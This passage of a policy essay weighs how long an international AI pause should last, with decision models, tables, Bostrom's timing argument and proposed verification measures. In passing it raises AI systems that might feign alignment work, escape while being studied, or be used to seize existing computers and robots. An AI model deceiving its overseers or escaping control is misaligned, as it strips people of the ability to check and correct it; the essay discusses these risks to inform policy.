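If the agreement is going to fail anyway, the world should get as much out of it as possible while it lasts. A government that has worked with expert-level AI for three years will have learned more about aligning it than one that spent those years with today's models.

Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but also might not be enough. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and an agreement designed for a long halt can still end early if leaders decide that they need less time. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He doubts that a decade would be enough if only people did the research, but he hopes that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might finish in a few years. MIRI worries that the early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that people may not be able to tell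 whether the systems are honestly trying to. If either worry is right, the extra AI capability gained under Plan A increases the danger without shortening the wait.

Plan A also requires good judgement from many regulators for years. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect that the company's model has become more capable, but the American regulator has only 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined to protect fish from an ocean data centre. By the time the regulator raises the matter, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. A ban on training new frontier models would leave much less room for such disputes.

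The same critic thinks a covert project would achieve little in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. He puts the chance that spies would find it at over 70%, and thinks the other powers would then probably bomb it, having destroyed their own factories. A project that stayed hidden might build a very capable AI but would have no robot factories to command, whereas under Plan A it could try to seize part of a huge existing fleet of computers and robots. Kokotajlo answers that a hidden stockpile is most valuable when nobody else has chips. I think the critic's argument is stronger if superintelligence needs a large industry to act on the world, and Kokotajlo's is stronger if intelligence alone is enough.

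They also disagree about whether the world would improve during a long halt. The critic hopes that America and China will be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now. Europe became far more democratic and peaceful over the past century, but that century included the Second World War. Other supporters of a long halt would use the time to raise human intelligence, perhaps through genetics, so that wiser people could make the decision. Kokotajlo expects a large rise across the whole population to take at least 40 years, and notes that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

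### When waiting stops paying

Scher and colleagues think leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the treaty against the risk of ending the treaty and building it themselves.

Suppose an agreement holds AI back, but each year there is a 0.5% chance that it fails and causes a catastrophe. Governments could instead end the agreement now and build an AI to take over enforcement, which has an 80% chance of giving a lasting exit and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The chance that the agreement holds for T years is 0.995^T, which falls to 80% after about 45 years. Waiting is therefore better if a completely safe exit will appear before then, and otherwise building the AI now is better.

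A later exit would probably carry some risk too. The table gives the longest wait, in years, that is still better than taking the 80% gamble today.

| Chance that the later exit works | Hazard of waiting 0.5% a year | 1% | 2% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| 95% | 34 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 85% | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Nobody could know in advance that a better exit was coming. Suppose a safe one might appear in exactly 30 years and, if it doesn't, people will take the old gamble then at the same odds. The guard has an 86% chance of lasting that long, so waiting is better only if the safe exit is at least 65% likely to appear.

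Permanent vigilance can beat the gamble on a single exit, even if no exit ever comes, as long as it keeps improving. If people halved the 0.5% annual hazard every 20 years, the total future hazard would be 0.2, and vigilance would have an 82% chance of holding forever. If each halving took 50 years, the chance would be 61%. This is the best argument for investing in standing institutions, but it requires them to improve for centuries, and most institutions get worse.

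In reality, the odds of the gamble would also change as research went on. Let q(t) be the chance that an attempt in year t succeeds, and h the constant yearly hazard of waiting. The chance of lasting until year t and then succeeding is

q(t) × e^(−ht).

Taking the derivative shows that this rises for as long as

q'/q > h,

where q' is the yearly increase in q. People should therefore keep waiting while research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion each year than the hazard takes away. If the chance of success is 50% and the hazard is 0.5%, it has to rise by at least a quarter of a percentage point a year. With a hazard of 6%, it has to rise by three points.

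The next table assumes that an attempt today would have a 20% chance of success, and that research halves the chance of failure every 5, 10 or 20 years. It shows how long it is best to wait and, in brackets, the resulting chance of a good outcome.

| Hazard of waiting | Failure halves every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 23 years (86%) | 36 years (78%) | 53 years (67%) |
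| 2% a year | 13 years (67%) | 18 years (54%) | 23 years (40%) |
| 6% a year | 7 years (46%) | 8 years (33%) | 7 years (24%) |

If a pause has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the best length is decades, as MIRI proposes. If the chance is 6%, roughly what Plan A estimates for its own deal, the best length is about seven or eight years, however hard alignment is. Much of the dispute over how long to pause is therefore about how well a pause would hold, and the difficulty of alignment may matter less.

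The 6% figure overstates the hazard, though, because the collapse of an agreement would start a race that might still turn out well, and the research done during the pause would still help. If a race would succeed half as often as a planned attempt, only half of the 6% should count toward the hazard, and the best wait in the middle column rises from 8 years to 14.

Gan reaches an equivalent rule in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If A is the total hazard still ahead on the way to safe AI, the chance of success is e^(−A). Pausing for a month of study removes a fraction m of A but adds w, the monthly hazard of standing still, so the pause is worthwhile when mA is greater than w. For example, if the chance of success is 20%, A is about 1.6. If a month of study removes 1% of that, the pause is worthwhile as long as standing still carries a hazard below 1.6% a month.

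Gan also assumes that knowledge lowers the hazard of standing still. Both sides of the comparison then shrink together, so a pause worth starting stays worth continuing until learning slows or some other drawback appears. That assumption fits the misuse of existing models, which better safeguards can reduce, but not nuclear war or a treaty's collapse, which alignment research does little to prevent. The hazard of a collapse may even rise, since growing compute leaves less time to catch a cheat. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the more hopeful possibility that AI could enforce promises a rising state cannot otherwise make binding, which would make a deal more stable over time.

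### Counting the people who would die while waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people already alive. He thinks it might cure ageing and disease, so he compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He reworks the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

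If people have 40 years left on average and a good outcome would give them 1,400 years, launching superintelligence raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't say such a risk would be acceptable. His other models account for further safety research, people who care less about distant years, and the falling value of each extra year, and he still finds that high risks are often worth taking.

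In the example above, counting deaths from ageing strengthens the case against waiting. If about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, a person's yearly risk of death behind the guard rises from 0.5% to 3%. The 80% gamble then beats waiting unless a safe exit appears within about seven years, compared with 45 years if only humanity's survival counts. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by decades about when to launch, because one counts individual deaths and the other counts only humanity's survival.

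For many of the parameter values he tried, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Under the stopping rule, this makes sense if people learn much faster once they have the actual system to study, since q'/q would be high for a short time and then fall. Plan A relies on a similar idea but has a longer pause. MIRI objects to both because a system dangerous enough to teach people what they need to know may also be dangerous enough to escape.

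Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances and sees Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as largely in favour of it. That is a little unfair, since the version posted on a forum opens with a warning that it leaves out other important factors, in particular how to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole. But those factors matter a great deal to most people. Parents who would accept a dangerous operation for themselves would not usually accept one that also killed their children if it failed.

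### How each belief goes wrong

People who believe in an exit tend to take bets that are too large. Their estimate of the chance of success comes from the people who built the system, who want to launch it. Competition makes this worse, because the most optimistic developer acts first. Suppose the real chance of success is 50%. Ten developers each estimate it independently, with a typical error of 15 percentage points, and each launches if its estimate is at least 70%. Any one of them has a 9% chance of launching by mistake, but the chance that at least one does is 62%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

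Better safety methods may not make deployment safer, because they can lead developers to launch sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally accept even more. If a new method cuts a reckless developer's risk from 30% to 15%, the developer may launch this year instead of waiting until the risk falls to 2%.

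Belief in an exit can also make people stop guarding against AI risk too soon. Smallpox has been eradicated, but two laboratories still hold the virus and must be watched. A government that announced the end of AI risk after a successful handover would struggle to fund inspectors the following year.

People who expect permanent danger make different mistakes, such as treating emergency powers as normal. Egypt's emergency law, which let the police hold people without charge, stayed in force almost continuously from 1981 to 2012. An AI treaty would need powers to track chips and researchers, and officials could use those powers against critics. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, oversight by several countries and openness as safeguards. These would help,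 but the case for accepting the risk weakens the longer the halt lasts, because a danger of abuse that is tolerable for ten years may not be tolerable for a hundred.

Another mistake is to repeat warnings until people stop listening. The American government introduced a colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism in 2002, never used its two lowest levels, and dropped it in 2011. People who believe in permanent vigilance can also miss a real exit. The officials who decide whether the conditions for lifting a halt have been met may owe their jobs to the halt, and if one condition is that "experts agree", a stubborn minority can block it for ever. If the risk of failure stayed at 0.5% a year, the chance that vigilance had failed would reach 50% after about 140 years.

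Supporters of a halt worry about the opposite failure, handing power to AI too soon. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* abhorred the idea of doing so in barely more than a decade, and wanted to use the growing public alarm to get Plan S adopted. Another replied that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia, so the world would eventually face the same choice again. Both could be right, in which case a longer halt is valuable only if people use it to improve that later choice.

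### What is worth doing either way

By the stopping rule, a measure is useful under both beliefs if it lowers the hazard of waiting or raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, without making the other worse. Several modest measures meet this condition.

Tools for verifying what data centres are doing come first, because they would make any pause last longer and a permanent regime couldn't work without them. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's argument, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and fitting it to new data centres would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to their cost. Engineers need to develop the equipment before a crisis, since governments that agreed to a pause tomorrow would have no reliable way to check compliance. Chips also need tracking early, because every chip that disappears before an agreement makes both a pause and a permanent guard less secure.

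Protection for whistleblowers and technical staff inside government would help catch violations and help leaders judge whether a proposed exit was safe. Kokotajlo suggests limiting the share of computing that companies use for research, for example to 20%, with the rest serving customers. The limit would slow the race and could be loosened later. Good security for model weights would prevent a theft from ending a pause early, and would matter just as much to a developer hoping to carry out a pivotal act.

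Alignment research raises the chance of success, and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI make waiting safer. These gains are reliably good only if somebody can also stop a premature launch, as the example of the reckless developer shows. Defences against disease and hacking reduce the harm from misuse during a pause, and would remain useful even if nobody ever found an exit.

More ambitious measures often fail the test. Building large numbers of monitored chips gives researchers more AI help but makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, and destroying chips does the reverse. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* recommends publishing all AI research, which fails because nobody could undo it if the deal collapsed. Giving inspectors full access and publishing only safety findings would keep much of the benefit and still allow full publication later.

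Before they start a pause, governments could also write down what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. MIRI proposes building up to its treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which would leave time for this. Fixed conditions would make it harder for an optimistic leader to end the pause early or for a comfortable bureaucracy to prolong it after the danger had passed. The judges should include people who work for neither the AI companies nor the agency that enforces the pause, and they should have to publish their reasons each time they decide not to end it.
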